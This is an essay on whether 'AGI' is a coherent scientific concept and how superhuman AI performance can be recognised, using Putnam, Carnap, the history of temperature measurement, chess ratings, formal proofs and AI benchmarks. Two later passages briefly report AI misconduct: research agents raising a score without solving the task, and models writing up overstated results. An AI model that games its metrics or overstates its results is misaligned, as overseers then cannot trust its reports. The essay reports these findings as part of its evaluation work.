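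Putnam (1973) supported this account with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers and seas contain a liquid indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but it has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When chemists later worked out the composition of water, they discovered what people had been talking about all along. If Putnam is right, the critics' third premise is false as a general rule.

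A defender of AGI could try the same method by pointing to people as they learn a trade or solve an unfamiliar problem, and saying that general intelligence is whatever enables them to do it. This works only if the samples have the right thing in common. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, describes natural kinds, such as gold and lemons, as classes whose usual features have some deeper mechanism holding them together. *Externalism without Essentialism* recounts Kripke's suggestion that if half the original samples of gold had been one substance and half another, people might have said that there were two kinds of gold or stopped using the word. If one capacity produces the correlations between test scores that g summarizes, pointing at people picks it out. If many overlapping processes produce them, as a rival explanation of g holds, there may be no single thing to pick out.

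Twin Earth also raises a problem that defenders of AGI seldom mention. XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, quenches thirst and fills lakes just as water does, but Putnam says it is not water. If "general intelligence" works like "water", a machine that matched people at every task by some other mechanism would not have general intelligence. Hardly anyone who forecasts AGI would accept that. They could answer that the term is more like "hunter", which Putnam treats as a different sort of noun. A hunter is anyone who hunts, whatever goes on inside them. But people who use "hunter" already know what hunting is. If "AGI" is a word of this sort, its defenders can define it without discovering a hidden mechanism, but they still have to say which activities count.

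### Replacing a rough concept with a sharper one

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, thought people should often stop looking for a rough concept's true meaning and build a better concept to replace it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1950 definition of this task, which he called "explication", as transforming "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases, fruitful for stating laws and making connections with other knowledge, and as simple as the other requirements allow.

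A scientific concept need not closely match ordinary usage. People used to call whales fish, but biologists excluded them because a concept of fish without whales was more useful. Carnap also noted that many scientific concepts began as categories, then became comparisons and finally numerical measures. For example, "warm" led to "warmer than" and then to temperature in degrees.

A rough concept can have several good replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* illustrates this with Carnap's work on what it means for evidence E to confirm a hypothesis H. Scientists may mean that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, or that it is higher than P(H), the probability of H before E. Suppose a test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent. It confirms the diagnosis in the second sense, but not in the first if the threshold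 is 50 per cent. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other, an absurd result that came from mixing assumptions about the two senses. Arguments about AGI risk a similar mistake when they combine a fact about superhuman performance at some tasks with a fact about breadth.

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that someone who replaces a concept has changed the subject and left the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many of the original problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when people state them more exactly. His answer is convincing for the concept of confirmation, but less convincing for an exact definition of AGI that is remote from what people wanted to know. A pass mark on a fixed set of exam questions is exact, for example, but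 anyone who asked whether machines will replace scientists could fairly complain that the exam answers a different question. People also need years of use, not just the wording, to judge whether a new definition is fruitful. Historians have studied this process most closely for temperature.

### How temperature became measurable

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used his own standard, according to NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 book by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge. To compare instruments, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The boiling of water, an obvious candidate, proved unreliable. When the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit.

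Air pressure accounted for part of the disagreement. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that dissolved air was another cause. He shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive the air out. According to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Experimenters had to create the conditions for a fixed point, and they eventually got a steadier reading by holding the thermometer in the steam above the water at a standard pressure.

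Thermometers with the same two fixed points could still disagree about the temperatures between them. Makers could mark 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, then divide the gap evenly, but liquids differ in how they expand. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read only 26. To find out which was right, an experimenter had to know how each liquid expands as temperature rises, and learning that required a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law, because the law linking the reading to the temperature cannot be tested without knowing the temperature by some other means.

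De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture at 50, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which was itself a claim about heat. Most theorists of the time explained heat by caloric, an invisible substance that flowed into bodies as they warmed, but they disagreed about how it behaved. John Dalton's version implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Theorists could not yet settle the matter, because they needed good thermometers to resolve their own dispute.

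In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. He did not try to prove that any thermometer gave the true temperature. He asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made, a property he called comparability. His mercury thermometers failed, because glass also expands and different kinds of glass expand differently. The NYU notes give his readings in degrees Celsius:

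| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of this range, two mercury thermometers that agreed at 100 degrees were 6.5 degrees apart. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one with much denser air than the other, and found that they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Some other gases did worse, and a thermometer filled with a sulphur compound differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320. Regnault concluded that air was the only filling to trust above 100 degrees.

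His test needed no theory of heat, but it did assume that a real property has only one value in a given situation, so two instruments that disagree cannot both be right. He also used mercury thermometers, which his own results had already discredited, to correct for the air in some thin connecting tubes in his apparatus. Chang defends this because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result, and because the test was whether the final readings agreed.

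Regnault was fortunate that one type of thermometer did clearly better than the others. He would have had no verdict if every type had failed, or if several had passed but disagreed with one another. Instruments can also agree and still be wrong because they share a fault, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* raises about measurement in general. Agreement counts for more when the instruments work in different ways. Another French physicist, Claude Pouillet, estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. All gave about −40°C, and they were unlikely to share a fault.

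The theory came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute temperature scale based on the theory of heat engines. He revised it after James Joule's work on energy, and worked with Joule to connect it to real gas thermometers. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". People start with a standard they know to be imperfect, such as the feeling of hot and cold, and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists worked out what temperature is at the same time as how to measure it, because neither question could be answered without the other. This circularity is an insoluble problem only if one insists on starting without any assumptions.

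### Phlogiston and general intelligence

Phlogiston had the opposite fate. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance of this name. The idea explained why a log leaves only a little ash, and it correctly grouped burning with the rusting of metals. The wood's loss of weight suggested that phlogiston had weight, but metals become heavier when they burn or rust, which suggested that its weight was negative. Some of its supporters accepted this. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by saying that burning materials combine with oxygen from the air. Chemists could collect and weigh oxygen, and its weight accounted for the gain. By about 1800 most of them had given up phlogiston.

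Phlogiston failed even though it had a theory behind it. Chemists could say what it was supposed to do in far more detail than anyone could say what temperature was. Caloric, which belonged to the same science as temperature, also had a theory. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the superiority of air thermometers from the properties of caloric. Physicists later rejected caloric in favour of molecular motion, but they kept the thermometers and the concept of temperature. An explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific term to succeed.

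Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston. She made the argument at the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025), which included a session on what AGI is or will be. In a summary posted the same day, she called general intelligence an outdated scientific concept that refers to nothing real, and said that a richer scientific framework could better explain anything it once explained. That framework describes a range of separate capabilities, which people, animals and machines have in different combinations. In the abstract of her 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she goes further and urges scientists to help "delegitimise" the concept in research and policy. She wants leaders to ask which capabilities people and the planet need and lack, instead of when AGI will arrive.

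Vallor's charge is more specific than Pinker's complaint of meaninglessness, and easier to test. It depends on her claim that a list of separate capabilities explains everything general intelligence was supposed to explain, and explains it better. Showing that intelligence has many parts is not enough. Temperature is a real and useful quantity, even though the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of an enormous number of molecules, none of which has a temperature of its own. Her claim is doubtful for people, because g scores predict success at school and work, but those scores give little reason to expect a general factor in machines. Her advice to policymakers does not depend on the comparison with phlogiston, because they might do better to ask about particular capabilities even if general intelligence is real.

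In reply, 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on a physics blog, accepts most of what Vallor says. Computers and people differ in several separate ways: memory, speed, the procedures they follow and the data they learn from. Much of what AI researchers want to reproduce consists of heuristics, fast but unreliable methods, and no heuristic is good for everything. General intelligence may well be a mirage as a scientific goal. But the post argues that AGI makes perfect sense as a product, and compares it to a word processor. Everyone knows what a word processor is, although no science of word processing identifies a single ability that all such programs share. Word processors changed office work because they took over enough of what secretaries did in the 1960s, even though people still write for a living. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that can do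 enough intellectual tasks for businesses to stop hiring people to do them.

This meaning of AGI can be used even if Vallor is right about the science, much as OpenAI's economic definition avoids any claim about g. But it makes a factual assumption. The post predicts that one product will take over many jobs because "a decent number of intellectual tasks do seem to come bundled together", and only evidence can show whether they do in machines. If each new task needed its own expensive system, AGI in this sense would still be a clear idea, but nobody would have built it. The economic meaning also supports fewer forecasts. The post warns against extrapolating general intelligence to any future machine, and says that this limits what superintelligence could be like. A prediction that AGI will soon design its own far more capable successors needs more support than the idea of a product that replaces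 workers.

### The test that temperature passed

Scientists kept the concept of temperature and abandoned phlogiston for two main reasons, neither of which required a finished theory in advance. First, independent ways of measuring temperature came to agree, while weighing different materials implied contradictory properties for phlogiston. Second, temperature appeared in laws that predicted new results, such as how the pressure of a gas changes as it warms, while defenders of phlogiston had to add an assumption to explain why metals gained weight.

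Psychologists already use a version of the first test, called construct validation, when they check whether different procedures meant to measure the same ability give consistent results. Intelligence is not a physical quantity, but that alone does not rule out the comparison. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that tests of people's sense of smell face the same problems as physical measurements, and that researchers solve them by the same gradual correction. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites Chang's history and finds no obstacle in principle to common scales for the cognitive abilities of people and machines. But in practice, according to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI evaluators often use improvised measures with no coherent theory connecting them. Halley made a similar complaint about thermometers.

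To pass the first part of the test, separately designed measures of general ability would have to rank AI systems in roughly the same order. Just as Regnault deliberately changed the glass and the density of the air, an evaluator can check for this agreement by changing the wording of the questions, the form of the answers and the people who set the test. Agreement would mean little if developers had trained the systems on all the tests, because the scores could then share a fault. Even if the measures agreed on the order, a system that scored 60 per cent on a test of AGI might not be twice as general as one that scored 30 per cent. Similarly, water at 60°C is not twice as hot as water at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

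Second, a general score would have to predict how well a system will do at tasks that no test included, and do so better than separate scores for each of its abilities. If the separate scores predict just as well, Vallor's richer framework is the better one and the general term adds nothing to the science.

Unlike words for temperature, "intelligent" is a term of praise, so measurements alone may not settle which abilities should count toward AGI. Some concepts in social science remain useful despite a similar difficulty. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt give the example of poverty, which has too many sides to fit on one scale without losing part of its meaning. Researchers measure it in several ways and choose among them according to their purpose. If measures of AI ability never converge, AGI could still be useful in the same way.

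## Recognising superhuman capability from results

Defenders of AGI can judge whether a machine does a particular task better than the best people even while the nature of intelligence is disputed. An evaluator needs only to name the task, set a success criterion that doesn't depend on the method, compare the machine with the best people under stated conditions, and rule out luck and leaked answers.

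Factoring a number is harder than checking the answer. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from insight, patience or a computer. But to judge ability from a result, an evaluator has to know who did the work. Chess tournaments ban phones because a good move is no evidence of a player's skill if a program suggested it.

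It is easy to get the comparison with people wrong. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduces the second version of a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed for testing AI, and lists faults in the first. Two people had scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private puzzles, which decided competitions, and outside researchers had tested paid online workers on the public ones. But nobody had tested a group of people on the private puzzles under consistent conditions. The first version was also too easy to show much superhuman ability. Very able people could solve over 97 per cent of it without much effort, so even a perfect score would have beaten theirs by less than three percentage points.

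Luck matters less in a long test, as *Universal Intelligence* notes about tests for people, though long tests cost more. It also matters less when the answers are hard to guess. Someone who guesses at 50 questions with four options each will get 12 or 13 right on average, but almost none if each answer is a long number. Leaked questions are harder to rule out than luck. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a computer-vision researcher warned that AI companies collect so much of the internet that test questions and their answers may well end up in the training data. Test-setters can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders find it harder to judge what a score means.

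Chollet adds a stricter condition, that developers should not be able to reach a high score by generating unlimited training data, because he wants to measure how efficiently a system learns. This condition is unnecessary for establishing superhuman capability, since a chess program that has practised against itself millions of times still beats the world champion.

### What a chess rating measures

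Chess has the best-developed version of this procedure. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born American physicist, devised the rating system that chess federations use. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A in a game between them is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 400 rating points raises this to 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to 1/(1 + 1/100), or about 99 points in 100 games. Ratings depend only on results, not on how players choose moves, so the same lead predicts the same score for a grandmaster, a program that searches millions of positions a second and a neural network that nobody fully understands.

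The formula works only for players on the same scale. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, and some lists rate the strongest chess programs above 3600, but the difference between these numbers means little. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would leave all its predictions unchanged, so a rating has meaning only relative to opponents the player is connected to by games, directly or through other players. The programs play almost entirely against one another, often under different time limits from those in human tournaments.

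Matches between people and programs could connect the two scales. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the ten strongest players in the world, by 5½ points to ½. Applied in reverse, the formula converts this 11-to-1 ratio into a lead of about 417 points. Six games are far too few for an exact figure, since the estimate would have fallen to about 280 if Adams had drawn one more game. Programs have improved greatly since then, and serious matches against them are rare because nobody doubts who would win. Chess programs are therefore certainly superhuman, but nobody knows exactly by how many points.

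### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics can provide a stricter test still, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on the strength of an opponent. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough s and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of this function has real part ½.

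The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that it first ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Reading the original at one line a second for eight hours a day would have taken a person about 600 days. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, which a small part of the program, the kernel, applies. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel, but they can check the proof without trusting its author or understanding how the author thought of it.

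People must still check that the formal statement and the definitions behind it match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. This is much less work than reading the proof, because the statement is only a few lines long.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other famous problems that AI solved in 2026, both with formal proofs. One is the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, where OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. The other is about percolation. Suppose someone connects neighbouring points on an infinite grid at random, each pair with the same probability. Above a critical probability, an infinite connected cluster appears. The proof shows that no infinite cluster exists at exactly the critical probability, in any number of dimensions from two upwards.

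Nobody could have leaked the answers to these problems, because nobody had them, but it is harder to be sure of that with less famous problems. A paper quoted in the Leiter Reports discussion describes AI-assisted solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers announced four of these solutions as new and later found earlier ones in print. Another problem had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors did not seem to realise they had solved it. The AI proofs were no less correct, but they were not evidence that AI had done what people had failed to do.

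Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how much of the work was Alpöge's and how much was Claude's. Anyone who calls Claude alone superhuman at proving theorems therefore needs a record of who did what, or a case where the model worked without expert help. Chandra and colleagues note such cases, in which people with no formal mathematical training prompted AI agents to solve open problems.

Publishing only the successes is less misleading for famous open problems than for ordinary ones, where it could make a lucky system look skilled. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, by the count in Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, using an average of about three hours of heavy computing per problem. Even with the other 410 unsolved, a success rate of 18 per cent is superhuman on a list of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

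### Fifty physics problems

Theoretical physicists usually have no proof checker, but many of their calculations end in a number that someone else can verify. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 problems from specialists, each with a definite, unpublished answer. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer no longer applied. One problem required redoing a five-dimensional spacetime calculation in four dimensions, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, copied the five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer. The changes were meant to catch systems that merely looked up the nearest published result.

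To avoid disputes over whether two formulas were equivalent, the graders gave the systems particular values for the quantities in each problem and asked for numerical answers, which are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access, both got 46. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, so the models had apparently memorised a great deal of it.

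Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. An examiner can therefore recognise a better answer than the one in the key, as long as they recheck the key when an answer disagrees with it. But if Astra had made the same error as a specialist, the graders would have marked its answer correct and had no reason to check it.

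The 98 per cent score is less certain than it sounds. Each system took the test only once, and if the problems are a fair sample of similar ones, 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89 per cent. Chandra and colleagues also cannot rule out leaks, because some specialists used AI tools while working out their solutions.

Whether the result is superhuman depends on how the task is defined. No physicist took the test, but Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring specialty would take considerably longer. On any single problem, Astra may only have equalled the best specialist, though at far lower cost. But the problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. If the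 task is to solve the whole set, Astra almost certainly outperforms every individual person.

### When checking is expensive

A physicist reaches a calculation of this kind only late in a project, after choosing a theory, finding a question worth asking and making it precise. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents are poor at this earlier work. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and they seldom replace a problem that is too hard with an easier one of equal interest. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify these impressions. There is no agreed way to score the choice of problems, so a claim that a machine is superhuman at it would be as hard to establish as to refute.

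Researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A method's score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that it recovers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. A lead of that size is hard to dismiss, although the comparison was with two researchers, not the best in the world. The agents also found unexpected ways to raise the score without solving the problem. An evaluator who ignores how a result was reached must therefore be sure that the score measures what people want, because a machine that is very good at raising scores will also find the flaws in them.

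Inventing a training method that works outside one test is harder to check, because the evaluator has to train models with it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could match a recent human invention that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for instance, the two models would have reached 51.5 and 50.2. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the human method, which is the kind of leak the fourth step is meant to exclude.

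Sometimes the only available check is an expert's opinion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew a machine had written the agents' papers, and that they may have favoured their own approach. A judgement like this takes the method into account, so it is weaker evidence than a Lean check, whether the work is accepted or rejected.

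Blind review removes one of those biases but can miss other errors. In December 2026, Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reported on 936 studies by AI agents. In a blind comparison, these studies scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers. Reviewers who ran the agents' code found flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text, so the high marks for rigour may partly reflect good presentation.

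In other fields, people disagree about what success is. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their training on written opinions, which often leave out the judges' real reasons, such as their views on economic policy. Someone who wants a machine to predict verdicts will count this as a failure, while someone who thinks judges should apply only the law may count it as an improvement. An evaluator could measure either ability, but has to choose one before calling any machine a superhuman judge.

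### Best performance and reliability

A test may show what a system can do at its best without showing how often it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

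Much of that fall is arithmetic. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The failure rate in everyday use also can't be inferred from the exam, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the remaining errors, and extra time to reason helps much less with it than with text. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months.

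How much reliability matters depends on whether someone can check the answers. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1 per cent of its attempts. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, and the proof checker Lean will identify it. The same model would be useless for a task where every attempt counts and nobody can tell good answers from bad. This is one reason machines could produce famous proofs while doing poorly at some ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities.

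A claim of superhuman capability should specify whether it is about a system's best attempt out of many, its average or its worst. Chess ratings reflect average performance, and published proofs reflect the best attempt. For a machine that prescribes drugs, the frequency of bad mistakes would matter more than either.

### From performance to intelligence

The argument so far holds whether or not the machines are intelligent. Chen and colleagues go further in their February 2026 article in *Nature*. They point out that people infer intelligence from what others say and do, without looking inside anyone's head to verify understanding, and they think the same standard should apply to machines.

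Chen and colleagues rely on more than one test. Erika Johnson, in an account of their article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a test in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a person 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people. The second level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, since few people reach it. Nine months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis provided a strong candidate for the third level.

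The argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor diagnoses the disease that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Many things could explain a single good answer, including luck and memory, but fewer could explain high-level answers to new questions across many fields. Intelligence is one of the explanations that remain, and according to Chen and colleagues, people already attribute it to one another on much weaker evidence.

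One reader of Leiter Reports objected that language models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and that someone with the same resources would do at least as well. This objection does not change the results, but it matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence. A commenter on Daily Nous quotes a reply from Chen and colleagues, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year. They are right about chess, but how well two people play does not show which of them would learn the next game faster.

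Another objection is that intelligence includes deciding what to do. Chen and colleagues compare language models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but speaks only when asked, and they consider such an oracle intelligent. A second reader of Leiter Reports replied that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system must be able to set its own goals. The recognition procedure cannot settle this disagreement, because the evaluator always names the task first.

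### The lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from results to intelligence, arguing that producing the right outputs is not enough. A large enough lookup table, he argues, could handle any task that a person does through a keyboard. It would contain a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and would only have to find the entry and print it. Maudlin writes that nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who programmed it.

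The example goes back to Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation up to a certain length and keep only those in which the machine's side is sensible. Whatever the other person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. This machine could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

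Nobody could build such a machine. If ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but rightly considers it beside the point, because he is arguing about what intelligence is, and a machine that can't be built can still serve as a counterexample to a definition. If the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" includes how a system works, no list of results can define it.

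Chen and colleagues, however, need results only as good evidence, not as a definition, and evidence can be good even if other explanations remain conceivable. The size of the table matters here because an evaluator does not have to rule out a table larger than the universe, which could not exist. Any real system that answers a vast range of new questions must work out most of the answers from something more compact. The table's programmers also could not have entered a proof of an open conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, unless someone had already found one.

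Maudlin's second argument, which does not depend on the table, is that an inference to the best explanation should take into account all the available information, including where a result came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that people have spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, he argues, good answers from an unaided person are evidence of intelligence, but the same answers from a machine that engineers built to produce them may not be. He would trust the inference more for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did.

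This is a fair account of how evidence works, but it does not show that language models lack intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models acquired their abilities. If so, they know too little about how the models are constructed to establish that the models only imitate intelligence. Evidence about how the models work is also mixed. A participant in the Leiter Reports discussion cited studies that trace how parts of a model continue a pattern that is new to it, which is hard to explain as simple recall. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

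None of this affects whether a machine is superhuman at a task. Chess players use real lookup tables, called endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces on the board. These tables are as unintelligent as Maudlin's, but they are superhuman at this task because a computer using them plays these positions perfectly, including some wins that take more than 500 moves and that no grandmaster could find.

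The objection does not affect OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, because a company can decide whether to replace its accountants without knowing whether the replacement truly thinks. But if a definition requires intelligence in Maudlin's sense, showing that a system meets it requires evidence about how the system works as well as what it achieves.

How a system works also matters for predicting what it will do next. A seven-piece chess tablebase gives perfect moves for positions with up to seven pieces, but none for positions with eight or more. Someone who knew only its record on the smaller positions would have no reason to expect this limit. An evaluator who cannot see inside a system can still look for such limits by testing it on tasks unlike any its developers prepared it for. Even a long list of superhuman results does not settle the question of generality, which is how far success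 on some tasks is evidence about others.

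## The comparison with aircraft and birds

The defenders argue that aircraft flew before engineers understood lift well. Their comparison between thinking and flying is older than the term AGI. *Artificial Intelligence: Building Birds Out of Beer Cans* (1987) used it against John Searle's attack on AI, and proposed general laws of intelligence that would cover people and machines as aerodynamics covers everything that flies. The fullest version of the comparison dates from 1995 and was not a defence of human-level AI.

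### Hayes and Ford's version

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Pat Hayes, who later rejected the notion of human-level intelligence, and the computer scientist Kenneth Ford wanted researchers to give up Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. They compared the test to an early mistake in aviation, which was to copy birds. Some people attached beaks to the front of their machines, and around 1900 an inventor patented a flying suit with feathered wings. The idea of flapping wings appears in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks and again in a 1911 textbook on aircraft design. Hayes and Ford think it made sense to copy as much as possible and see what was needed, because nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. The beak, for example, might have been essential for stability.

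In their account, progress came when builders stopped copying birds and set goals for what a machine should do. The Wright brothers treated lift, power-to-weight ratio, sideways balance and steering as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which a bird has. Their machines also helped the science. A bird's wing is so complex and flexible that it is hard to get the idea of an aerofoil, a shape that produces a lot of lift for little drag, from one. Once experimenters had discovered the aerofoil in artificial wings, they could recognise one in a gull's wing, and the same aerodynamics now explains both.

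Hayes and Ford compared psychology to the study of birds, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics. Hiding a computer's inhuman talents so that it can pass for a person would be like gluing feathers to an airplane. They predicted that a machine built from AI techniques would be superhuman in some ways and "curiously inept in others", which fairly describes AI systems thirty years later. They also complained that Turing's test detects only complete success. A glider that stays up for a minute is better than one that stays up for ten seconds, but both would fail to pass for a bird.

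### How much builders owed to birds

The history only partly supports Hayes and Ford. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* also reports that the bird model often held designers back. Until near the end of the First World War, nearly all aircraft had thin wings with hollow undersides, like a bird's. These had no room for a strong internal beam, so they needed external struts and wires, which added drag. When designers tried flat undersides, the wings performed at least as well and had room for the beam. Louis Blériot's early airplanes, like birds, had no vertical tail, which airplanes need.

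But those thin, curved wings did fly, and their shape came from birds. The Wrights also controlled roll much as birds do. Wires twisted the rear edge of one wing downwards, which increased the lift on that side and tilted the aircraft. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed his theory of lift, which describes how air circulates around a wing, after watching herring gulls follow his ship across the Atlantic. He presented it in 1894, and it later became central to aerodynamics.

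Hayes and Ford therefore draw too sharp a contrast between copying nature and pursuing functional goals. Birds gave aircraft builders many of their ideas, good and bad, and the builders had to test which ones worked. But people agreed that airplanes flew without requiring them to resemble birds.

### What the Wright brothers measured

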